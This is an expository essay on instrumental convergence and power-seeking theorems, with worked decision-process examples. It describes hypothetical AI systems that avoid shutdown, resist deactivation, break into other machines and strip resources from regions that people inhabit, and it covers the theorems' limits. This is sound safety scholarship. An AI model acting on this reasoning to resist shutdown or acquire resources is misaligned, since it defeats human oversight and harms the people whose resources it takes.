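# Deriving instrumental convergence and power-seeking from first-principles mathematics

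## What is being asked when we ask whether mathematics alone could teach a machine to seek power?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same instrumental goals are useful for many different final goals. An agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Someone who wants to visit a sister in Lisbon and someone who wants to climb a mountain in Peru have unrelated final goals, yet both need money and good enough health to travel. The claim matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, because the instrumental goals usually listed include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged and getting resources. A machine with those goals could come into conflict with the people who run it even if nobody had given it a hostile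 goal.

The early arguments for instrumental convergence were informal. Later researchers proved versions of it as theorems about idealised decision-makers. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), for instance, showed that in many formal environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Such proofs use no facts about people, computers or electricity, so a system that had learned only mathematics might arrive at the theorems unaided. We can ask whether it could do so and, separately, whether anything dangerous would follow.

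### Two statements of the claim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the first well-known version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a March 2008 conference. He expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to model their own operation, improve themselves, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. They will also tend to protect their utility functions, which assign each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

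Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot that plays chess. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, he reasons that a robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so any action that permits a shutdown scores very low by the robot's own measure. More computing power means better chess, so the robot also has a reason to break into other machines. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later essay, specifies the robot's utility function as winning as many games as possible against good players. Survival is not part of that function and matters only because the robot has to exist in order to win.

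Omohundro meant the argument to hold for any architecture, and his list includes theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. But he also defined an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal "by taking actions in the world". A program that only prints proofs does not clearly fit that definition. Printing is a sort of action, but it is far from obvious that the program chooses what to print in order to affect anything outside the proof.

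The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the claim more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He listed self-preservation, the preservation of one's final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return every year for good instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

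Each item on Bostrom's list comes with conditions. An agent has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only if its goal extends some way into the future and its continued presence would help achieve it. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. An agent that arrives after rivals have taken everything valuable may gain little by seeking resources. Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence claim with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, an observer who knows how intelligent a machine is can predict a fair amount about the intermediate steps it will take, but little about its final goal.

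Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, clarifies two points. First, a convergent strategy has to beat the alternatives for most goals, not merely help. A $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco would get a traveller there, but a $400 ticket does the same and leaves more money for everything else. Second, an agent can follow a convergent strategy without having a special component for it. Aeroplane passengers have all bought tickets because they wanted to go somewhere, and it would be a mistake to infer that they enjoy buying tickets. Likewise, failing to find a separate "desire for power" in a machine would not rule out power-seeking.

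### Minsky's machine

The example closest to mathematics goes back to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. He imagined a machine tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs faster. The story circulates second-hand. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) takes it from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, in which the machine converts the whole solar system, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky.

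A machine that has found a proof might keep using resources to recheck it, even though the proof itself is finite. Bostrom considered a similar case, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, stopping is never the better choice. Bostrom also gives a mathematical example with no natural end point, a machine that values only calculating the decimals of pi.

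In Minsky's story, the machine's goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis is purely mathematical, but its plan is physical. The plan depends on many facts the machine knows about the planet, including that computation runs on hardware, that people make hardware out of matter, that matter is within reach, and that the inhabitants might object. The example therefore gives a reason to doubt that a machine with a *goal* about a harmless subject will itself be harmless. It leaves open whether *training data* about a harmless subject would keep a machine harmless, since a machine that had never encountered the idea of a planet could not plan to dismantle one.

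### Choice as a mathematical object

Some critics rejected the argument at an earlier point. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Waser, who argued that cooperation and trade are also convergent aims and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. They also cite Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. Turner and colleagues record a different suspicion, that the worry comes from picturing machines as people. Formal models help most with this last objection because they contain no psychology. Turner and colleagues use a formal model called the Markov decision process (MDP).

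An MDP consists of states, actions and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. For example, a woman leaving work stands at a street corner. If she turns left, she reaches a café and stays there. If she turns right, she reaches a square, from which she can go to a cinema or a library and stay there. These five places are the states, and her choices at each place are the actions. Each action here has one certain result, but an action can have several possible results, as when roadworks close the way to the square one evening in ten.

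A reward function gives each state a number for how much the decision-maker gains from each period spent there. Suppose the café is worth 5 per quarter of an hour, the cinema 6, the library 2, and the corner and the square nothing. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. The woman has a choice at the corner and another at the square, so she has four policies.

To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time, and most models give later rewards less weight. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. A route through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is worth

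R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and where chance plays a part, one takes the average over the possible routes. For simplicity, let the evening run on without end. With γ at 0.9, going to the café is worth 45 and going to the cinema 48.6, so she should turn right, although it means a quarter of an hour in the square for nothing. With γ at 0.5 the café is worth 5 and the cinema 3, and an impatient woman should turn left. An optimal policy is one that collects at least as much expected reward as any other. In the finite models that Turner and colleagues study, every reward function has at least one.

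Optimality is a demanding idealisation that specifies the best rule, but not how to find it, how difficult the search would be, or whether a real machine would come close. Turner and colleagues use optimal policies as a stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leave extending their results to learned behaviour for later work.

Even this small example suggests why the theorems are possible. Suppose γ stays at 0.9 and we assign the rewards 6, 5 and 2 to the café, the cinema and the library in every possible order. Turning right is best in four of the six orders. The right turn leads to two of the three places where an evening can end, and the count uses no facts about the woman's tastes.

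### A system that knows only mathematics

A mathematics-only system is an AI system trained only on mathematics (definitions, theorems, proofs and perhaps computations), with no data about people, the physical world or the system itself. This excludes even a school exercise about two trains or a footnote thanking a colleague, because both contain information about the world outside mathematics.

The hope that such a system would be safe rests partly on its ignorance. A system can't deceive its operators without some idea that it has them, or copy itself onto another computer without some idea of what a computer is. If none of this is in the data, the plans in Minsky's story and in Omohundro's look out of reach. Proposals to make AI safer by restricting what it learns draw on the same intuition. The other reason for hope is that a separate and much simpler program can check a formal proof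 line by line, so a mathematician could use the result without trusting the system that found it.

The theory of agents is hard to separate from mathematics because it is itself mathematics. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a function that assigns probabilities, and a policy is another function. A student could work through the whole subject as exercises in linear algebra and probability without thinking about robots. A filter that removed every mention of people and machines from the training data could therefore leave all of this theory in place. Even if the filter also removed decision theory, the axioms from which decision theory follows would remain.

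### From axioms to action

Five steps lie between a set of axioms and a system that seeks power: derivation, selection, self-location, disposition and means.

*Derivation* is the step from the axioms to the result. The theorems follow from ordinary mathematics, so any system that can prove things could in principle derive them. But the system would also have to arrive at the definitions, because it can't prove a theorem about policies without the concept of a policy.

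*Selection* is harder to picture. Infinitely many truths follow from the same axioms, and nearly all of them are of no interest to anyone, so something has to lead the system to this result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems in their model of resource-seeking are not mathematically hard, which suggests that the main obstacle is finding a reason to ask the question.

*Self-location* means the system recognises that a theorem about any agent also applies to itself. Arbital argues that a program will not see more computing power as useful to acquire unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more resources. A mathematics-only system has no data on either point.

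A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way. The theorems show which actions are optimal if an agent is maximising a particular reward. A system can prove them without having any tendency to act on them. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that belief cannot motivate action without some desire. Philosophers dispute that view, and Bostrom deliberately did not rest his case on it, but it does distinguish knowing that power is useful from pursuing it.

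The last step, *means*, requires actions that affect the world. Omohundro's chess robot can resist someone who tries to unplug it. A program that only outputs a string of symbols to a proof checker can do much less, though it could perhaps still have some effect if a person reads the string.

The steps put the evidence in order, so that an experiment on whether a system can prove a theorem is not mistaken for evidence of what the system would do with it. Real systems need not follow the steps in sequence and may skip some. Arbital describes one shortcut, in which programmers give a system more computing power, the system starts to achieve its goals better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour accompanied the improvement. Such a system could acquire a habit of gathering resources without having derived, selected or understood anything. Evolution similarly made human curiosity a drive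 of its own, so people seek information without first calculating what it is worth. The chess robot can do without the general theorem if its model of its surroundings is good enough for it to work out that being unplugged means fewer games. People can also carry out steps for a system, for example by picking one theorem from a long list of its results and giving it to a second system that has internet access.

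## What exactly do the theorems prove?

In the street-corner example, turning right, towards the square where the woman can choose the cinema or the library, was best in four of the six ways of assigning three different rewards to the places where her evening can end. In a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues prove that majorities of this kind do not depend on the particular rewards. They also give conditions under which the same is true in much larger models.

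### Separating the map from the goal

Their first move is to separate what an environment allows from what anyone wants in it. Take a starting state and a policy, and count how often the policy leads to each state, with a visit t steps from now counting as γᵗ of a visit. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's state visit distribution:

f(γ) = Σₜ γᵗ × (the probability of being in each state at step t)

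With γ at 0.9, the route to the café includes 1 visit to the corner and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 visits to the café. The route to the cinema includes 1 visit to the corner, 0.9 to the square and 8.1 to the cinema. A route's value is the number of visits to each state times the reward there, summed over all states. With the earlier rewards, this gives 9 × 5 = 45 for the café and 8.1 × 6 = 48.6 for the cinema, as before.

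Rewards come in only at the last step. The set of visit distributions available from a state s, written F(s), depends on the environment alone, and it gives the word "options" an exact meaning. F(s) has one member at the café, two at the square and three at the corner. (The woman has four policies, but if she turns left it makes no difference what she would have done at the square.)

Some options never matter. Suppose she could also spend the evening walking back and forth between the cinema and the library. She would get a mixture of the two rewards, which can't be better than staying at the better place. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, and most of their conditions concern only non-dominated options.

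### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. The value of an optimal policy measures how well an agent can do on one goal, so they average that value over many goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s, γ) is the value of an optimal policy for R that starts in s, and E is the average over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front converts the total reward into an amount per period. Without it, the totals would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

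Suppose each place's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At the café the woman can only stay, so V* is R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R, which averages 1/2. At the square she goes to whichever of two places has the higher reward, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. So POWER is 1/2 at the café and 2/3 at the square, whatever the discount rate.

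The same calculation works for a fork with n end states. The chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the average of the largest is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). For ten end states, the average is 10/11. POWER therefore rises with the number of end states, but each new one adds less than the one before.

POWER depends on how often the agent can visit states as well as how many it can reach. In one example from Turner and colleagues, the agent can stay in its current state or move to a neighbouring one, from which it must return immediately. It can therefore occupy the neighbouring state only every other period, however high the reward there. POWER at the first state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 for a completely impatient agent to 7/12 for a completely patient one.

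Another of their results shows why irreversible choices matter most. If an agent can reliably move from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so a patient agent loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can immediately reverse.

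However, POWER depends on the distribution of goals. Suppose the café is certain to have a reward of 1 and everywhere else a reward of 0. The café then has the highest POWER on the map, even though the woman can do nothing there except stay. Anyone who says that the square gives more power than the café therefore has to explain in what sense this is true in general.

### What "most" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, and no obviously neutral way to say what share of them has some property. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping reward functions into orbits. The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that can be made by shuffling its rewards among the states. With rewards of 6, 5, 2, 0 and 0 for the five places on the woman's map, the orbit has 60 members. Because an orbit is always finite, one can count how many of its members have the property.

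The claim that one option does at least as well as another holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, the first option does better under at least as many reward functions as the second does, ignoring ties. The definition is the same for distributions over reward functions, where an orbit consists of all the shuffled versions of a distribution. A distribution that treats all states alike, such as the independent uniform draws above, is the only member of its orbit, so any claim that holds for most distributions must hold for that one.

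This use of "most" is slightly loose, since a claim would qualify even if every orbit had as many cases against it as for it. Each main result therefore has a second part, giving a condition under which the reverse claim fails. When that condition holds, at least one orbit has more cases for the claim than against it.

Two claims can also each hold for most distributions without both holding together for most. Suppose most distributions give state A less POWER than state B, and most give B less than C. These two majorities may contain different distributions, so most distributions need not rank all three in the order A, B, C.

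### The swap

The main proof is short, and the woman's evening contains all of it. Suppose she cares only about her average reward in the long run, so that passing through the square costs her nothing. These are the six ways to assign the rewards 6, 5 and 2, and what happens to each when the café and the cinema exchange rewards:

| Café | Cinema | Library | Better turn | Better turn after the swap |
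|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 2 | left | right |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | left | right |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | right | left |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | right | left |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | right | right |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | right | right |

Now let the rewards be any numbers. If turning left is strictly better, the café's reward, c, is higher than both the cinema's reward, m, and the library's. If we swap the café's and cinema's rewards, turning left gets her only m, while turning right lets her have c. Turning right is then strictly better, because c is higher than m.

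The swap therefore turns every reward function that makes left better into one that makes right better, and both belong to the same orbit. It can't turn two different reward functions into the same one, because a second swap would restore both originals. So in any orbit, at least as many reward functions make right better as make left better. The surplus comes from reward functions that give the library the highest reward, because these make right better both before and after the swap.

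In the full orbit of 60, which also moves rewards to the corner and the square, the count is 40 to 20.

For a fork with n end states, the dead end is best only if it has the highest of n + 1 rewards. In a random ordering, each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). That is one in three for the woman and one in a thousand for a fork with 999 end states. Getting these figures requires counting all the orderings, because a single swap only guarantees that right is best in at least as many orderings as left. Turner and colleagues suspect that more complex environments create stronger incentives to seek power, but they leave open whether an environment with a million such swaps must have stronger incentives than an environment with one.

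### Options at any discount rate

The example above ignored the time it takes to cross the square. With γ = 0.5 and no reward in the square, going left is better in four of the six orderings, because the café is one step away and the other places are two steps away. Swapping the rewards of the café and the cinema no longer swaps the values of the two routes.

Adding a lane between the corner and the café repairs the argument. Both turns now lead to an intermediate place and then to an end state. If the lane swaps rewards with the square, and the café with the cinema, then the left-hand route and the route to the cinema swap values exactly, so the proof works at every discount rate. In the paper's terms, the options on the right "contain a copy" of the options on the left, meaning that there is a way to swap states in pairs that turns every option on the left into one on the right.

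Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, s and s′. If the options at s contain a copy of all the undominated options at s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If s also has an undominated option outside the copy, the reverse claim fails for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The square and the lane meet both conditions, because the woman can do everything from the square that she can do from the lane, with the places renamed, and she can also go to the library.

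Proposition 6.9 is about choosing between two actions in the same state. Suppose the options after turning right contain a copy of the options after turning left. Two conclusions follow, each with a condition of its own:

- If the agent can't return to the starting state after turning left, then turning right leads to at least as much POWER on average, for most distributions.
- If the agent can reach the places beyond the two turns only by taking one of those turns (or an action with exactly the same effects), then turning right is at least as likely to be optimal, for most distributions.

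The second condition rules out cases such as a side street from the corner to the cinema. If there were one, the swap would also change the value of that route, and the pairing might fail. If an undominated option is left over on the right, the reverse claims fail for discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, as in Proposition 6.6.

Turner and colleagues suggest applying their results to a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Immediately breaking the vase removes options and adds none, so optimal policies should tend to avoid it. But they admit that the symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy. The woman's map failed the test because one side was one step longer than the other, and real environments are much less tidy than a map with five places.

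### The long run and the off switch

The paper's most widely applicable results drop the discount rate and compare policies by average reward per period over unlimited time. A policy's value then depends only on the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state, not on how it gets there. This section calls each such division of time a "long-run outcome" (the paper's term is "recurrent state distribution"). For example, the agent might spend all its time in the café, or divide it equally between two states that lead to each other.

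For POWER, Proposition 6.12 uses the same condition as before, but with long-run outcomes instead of complete routes. The square therefore has more POWER than the café on the original map, without the lane.

The main result, Theorem 6.13, compares a large set D and a small set D′ of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach from its starting state. Suppose D contains a copy of D′, and no undominated outcome outside D and D′ involves a state that appears in them. Then for most distributions, an optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D also has an undominated outcome that is not part of the copy, the reverse claim fails. Turner and colleagues expect many environments to meet these conditions because they have repeated parts. For example, a robot that can move freely between three similar rooms has three matching sets of long-run outcomes.

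Corollary 6.14 is the result about shutdown. Suppose an agent can reach at least two states where it could stay forever. For any one of these states, most distributions make the best long-run outcome at least as likely to be something other than staying there as to be staying there. If there is a third such state, it is false that most distributions make staying at least as likely as not staying. The proof swaps that state with one of the others and applies Theorem 6.13.

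The corollary is about where an agent stays, not which states it passes through. For most goals, a robot does better to end up somewhere other than standing still in the centre of a room forever, but it may still cross the centre on its way. Shutdown is different because models usually represent it as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave. An agent that would do better elsewhere in the long run must therefore never enter it. This is why optimal agents tend to avoid being switched off, even without a fear of death or a reward for survival.

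Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules of movement but allow any reward function in place of the usual score. In the position they discuss, a player who goes left dies immediately and enters a "game over" state. The other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes that the player can't reach by going left. Going left is therefore a mistake under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the real score.

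The corollary shows that most goals make it optimal to avoid the particular death in this example, which is much weaker than showing that most goals make it optimal to stay alive. In the model, the "game over" state shows the final position of the board, so dying somewhere else is a different outcome. A reward function could give its highest reward to a screen on which the player lies dead in the top right-hand corner, and going left would be a mistake under that reward function too.

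Results proved for unlimited patience, where the discount rate is 1, also may not hold for an agent that is only very patient. POWER changes continuously as the discount rate approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work.

### When more power is not the better choice

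Turner and colleagues prove that an action can lead to more POWER without most goals favouring it. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a note that corrects an earlier interpretation of their theorem, illustrates this with an example that Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, suggested.

A school-leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. They can still go to college after trade school, so trade school keeps all three careers open, while college keeps only two. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, the best career requires college two times out of three, and going to trade school first would be a detour.

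The appendix to the paper gives figures for an environment of this kind, with independent uniform rewards and a discount rate approaching 1. The action that keeps three outcomes open leads to a POWER of 3/4, and the other action leads to 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal with probability 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3. POWER averages how much an agent could gain, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best.

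The example rules out any general theorem that agents head for the state with the most power. The two measures do agree when a choice is between two actions that lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

Another problem is that POWER measures what an agent could achieve with an optimal policy, even if the agent is unlikely to find that policy. A person could follow a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that this person has the power to win the lottery. The paper gives the example of an agent that chooses between two rooms, each with an astronomical number of buttons. In the first room, half the buttons lead to one outcome and half to another. In the second room, two buttons lead to two different outcomes, and all the rest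 lead to a third. The second room has more POWER because it offers more outcomes. But an agent that learns by pressing buttons at random will almost certainly never find the two special ones, so in practice the first room gives it more control. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for such agents, which replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows, but their main theorems use the original.

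The theorems also assume that the model has finitely many states and that the agent always knows which state it is in. Most real tasks don't meet these conditions, and real systems rarely learn optimal policies. Irregular randomness can also prevent one set of options from containing an exact copy of another. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold despite these complications, but they haven't proved it.

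Perhaps the most important limit is that the theorems give every member of an orbit equal weight. A sensible goal counts as much as a scrambled version of it, although nobody chooses a machine's goals by shuffling rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking. That may be right, but it is a judgement about how hard design is and does not follow from the theorems.

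The paper also makes two claims that it doesn't prove. One is the conjecture that, for discount rates close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The other is that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. The models contain a single decision-maker, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power from anyone else.

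### An agent that doesn't care

Benson-Tilsen and Soares address resources directly, with a different kind of model. They divide a universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action for each one. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Unused resources carry over in full to the next step. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states, and it follows a plan that maximizes this sum.

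The agent is indifferent to a region if it assigns the same utility to every state of that region. The theorems show when such an agent will interfere with the region anyway.

The central concept is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that produces at least one new resource and never leaves the agent with less than it put in. The plan may need resources to start, as with the intended example of solar panels, which take energy to make but eventually produce at least that much. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

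Theorem 1 concerns a region the agent is indifferent to. If the agent has an optimal plan that leaves enough resources unused for a cheap lunch in that region, then at least one optimal plan extracts resources there. Adding the cheap lunch does not lower the plan's utility, so the new plan is still optimal. The theorem shows only that the agent might interfere with the region.

For Theorem 2, let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from this one. If a cheap lunch here would provide the resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than u, then every optimal plan extracts resources from this region. The proof compares leaving the region alone, which gets the agent at most u from everywhere else, with taking the cheap lunch, which lets it get more. The agent is indifferent to the state of the region itself, so that state adds the same utility either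 way.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the extra utility from elsewhere exceeds the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states, every optimal plan still extracts resources from the region.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy "Bit Universe". Each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a cell between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, but it may give some regions more weight than others and some no weight at all.

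For example, suppose an agent starts with no energy and there are two regions of four cells each. The agent is indifferent to the first region and wants 1s in the second, which contains only 0s. If it leaves the first region alone, it has to burn two cells of the second to change the other two, and it ends with two 1s. If it burns the whole first region, it can change all four cells of the second and end with four 1s. If it also valued an untouched first region at 1, leaving that region alone would be worth 3 in total, and burning it would still be worth 4. The agent would leave the first region alone only if it valued an untouched region at more than 2.

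Even an agent that gives a region positive weight may not treat it well. Every optimal plan for such an agent leaves at most one 0 in the region and turns the remaining cells into 1s or burns them. If people lived there and wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s, they would almost certainly lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer critics who expect powerful machines to trade with people or ignore them. In the model, an agent trades with the inhabitants of a region only as long as trade brings it more than taking the resources by other means. Even if there is plenty of energy elsewhere in space, an agent that can collect resources in both places will do so unless collecting them on Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, because each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other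 living matter on it contain about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy on average.

Those two figures are facts about the Earth. The theorems have the form "if there is a cheap lunch in this region, then …", and someone could prove them using only mathematics, without knowing whether any region contains one. Turner and colleagues' results are also conditional, since they depend on which states an agent can reach.

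Turner and colleagues count goals, and accept that some are better served by the smaller set of options. Theorems 2 and 3 involve no counting and apply to every utility function that meets their conditions. However, they assume a model in which extra resources never hinder the agent and regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries between regions. They also point out that an agent would have to be nearly omniscient to find the best plan, so the theorems don't show when a limited agent would begin to behave like this.

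The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is also outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation hard to express. To represent death, a modeler has to add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions when certain regions enter certain states. To represent computing power, the modeler could let the agent act only once every hundred turns until it obtains a particular resource. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call these solutions somewhat ad hoc. Turner and colleagues' model needs a similar addition, because its agent has a reason to avoid shutdown only if the modeler includes shutdown as a state.

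## Do the results hold for systems that are not perfect optimisers?

The theorems of Turner and colleagues, like those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, describe agents that always find the best plan, so a critic could accept every proof and still doubt that it applies to real machines. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption and shows that similar majorities appear for agents that choose carelessly, agents that settle for "good enough", and even agents that try to do as badly as possible. The result depends on whether changing an agent's goal changes where it ends up.

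### Where the proof used optimality

Only one step of the swap argument depends on how the woman at the street corner makes decisions, and the other steps are counting. In that one step, exchanging the café's reward with the cinema's changes her turn from left to right because she always goes where the reward is highest.

Turner and Tadepalli keep the counting and replace the step about the woman with a condition. They consider any decision procedure that takes a goal parameter, θ (theta), and gives a probability for each outcome. The parameter is usually a reward function, but it can be any setting whose parts one can shuffle. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a single shuffle that does the following for every θ:

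if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then the shuffled parameter θ′ gives p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′).

To prove that B then has the majority, take any orbit (all the shuffled versions of one parameter) and apply the shuffle to each member that favours A. By the condition, every result favours B. Every result is also in the same orbit, because two shuffles in a row make another shuffle. Different members give different results, because the shuffle can be reversed. The orbit therefore has at least as many members that favour B as favour A. The proof does not depend on how the procedure reaches its decisions or whether they are good.

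Theorem 3.6 strengthens this to a majority of n to 1. It requires n shuffles that each turn a parameter favouring A into one favouring B, with no two shuffles ever leading to the same parameter. Every orbit then has at least n times as many members favouring B. Suppose the road on the right led to 999 places instead of two. Any set of rewards that sends the woman left has its highest reward at the café. Swapping that reward with each of the 999 others gives 999 different sets, because each puts the highest reward in a different place. This answers the question Turner and colleagues left open about whether more swaps mean a stronger tendency.

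The theorem is easy to prove because most of the difficulty is now in meeting its condition. Someone still has to show, for each procedure, that shuffling the goal changes the outcome. Nobody can determine this for a large neural network just by inspecting it.

### Careless choosers and fixed habits

Suppose the woman chooses a little randomly. In a standard model called Boltzmann rationality, she picks each place with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the place's utility and T is a "temperature" that sets how random she is. At a temperature near zero she almost always picks the best place, and at a very high temperature she picks almost evenly. The table gives her probability of turning left when the three places have rewards 6, 5 and 2, ignoring the time she spends walking. Each row covers two of the six possible orders of the rewards. The last two columns are for women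 with habits.

| Café's reward | T = 1 | T = 5 | Always turns left | Adds 3 to the café's reward, then picks the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 27% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1% | 20% | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, she is more likely to turn right in four of the six orders, the same as a perfect optimiser. At a temperature of 5, she is more likely to turn right in all six. Even when the café is the best place, she chooses the cinema or the library more often than the café. So making an agent more careless doesn't necessarily weaken its tendency towards the larger set.

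The woman who always turns left isn't retargetable, because swapping rewards never changes her choice. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule "stubborn". The woman in the last column does respond to rewards, but she likes the café enough to turn left in four of the six orders, which reverses the usual majority. If the café offers 5 and the cinema 6, she turns left, and she still turns left if the two rewards are swapped. If the rewards differed by more than 3, her fondness for the café would never change her choice and the usual majority would return. So retargetability depends on the range of goals as well as on the system.

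Turner and Tadepalli prove the n-to-1 result for several other rules:

- satisficing, which picks at random among the options that reach some threshold;
- picking the best of a few options drawn at random;
- quantilising, which picks at random from some top fraction of the options;
- always picking the worst option.

More generally, the result covers any decision rule whose probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. The larger set of options must contain n copies of the smaller one, and the swaps must leave the full list of options unchanged.

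The satisficing example shows how weak such a tendency can be. Pac-Man can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 is more likely to survive than die in two of the six orders, and equally likely to do either in the other four. The theorem holds because it ignores ties and death is never more likely than survival.

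Learning by trial and error can meet the condition too. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner with five possible actions, each with a fixed reward, and 100 trials. It usually repeats the action that has worked best so far, but with probability ε it tries another. The chance that it ends up choosing the best action is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, which is about 92% when ε is 0.1. If the best action swaps rewards with another, the learner will probably end up choosing that one instead. So for any four of the actions, the ways of assigning the rewards that make the learner more likely to choose one of those four than the fifth outnumber those that make the fifth more likely by at least four to one.

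### Leaving the first room

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure, and ask whether a player will leave the first room. Suppose the reward depends only on the screen at step 1,000. Many more screens are possible for a player who has left the room, since there are more places to be and more items to carry. Leaving is therefore best under most reward functions.

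Real designers wouldn't assign a separate reward to every screen, so a more realistic version calculates the reward by adding up fixed values for four kinds of item: keys, swords, torches and amulets. A player who stays in the first room can only get a key. If the player finds the best result, swapping the key's value with that of each other item shows that assignments of values that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least three to one.

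A player trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards, might never find it. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never got the first key. No choice of values for the items could make it leave the room, so it wasn't retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword, and swapping the values of the key and the sword would then change whether it left. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that algorithms generally become more retargetable as they improve. On their account, the reinforcement learners of 2022 were harmless because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to resist their designers.

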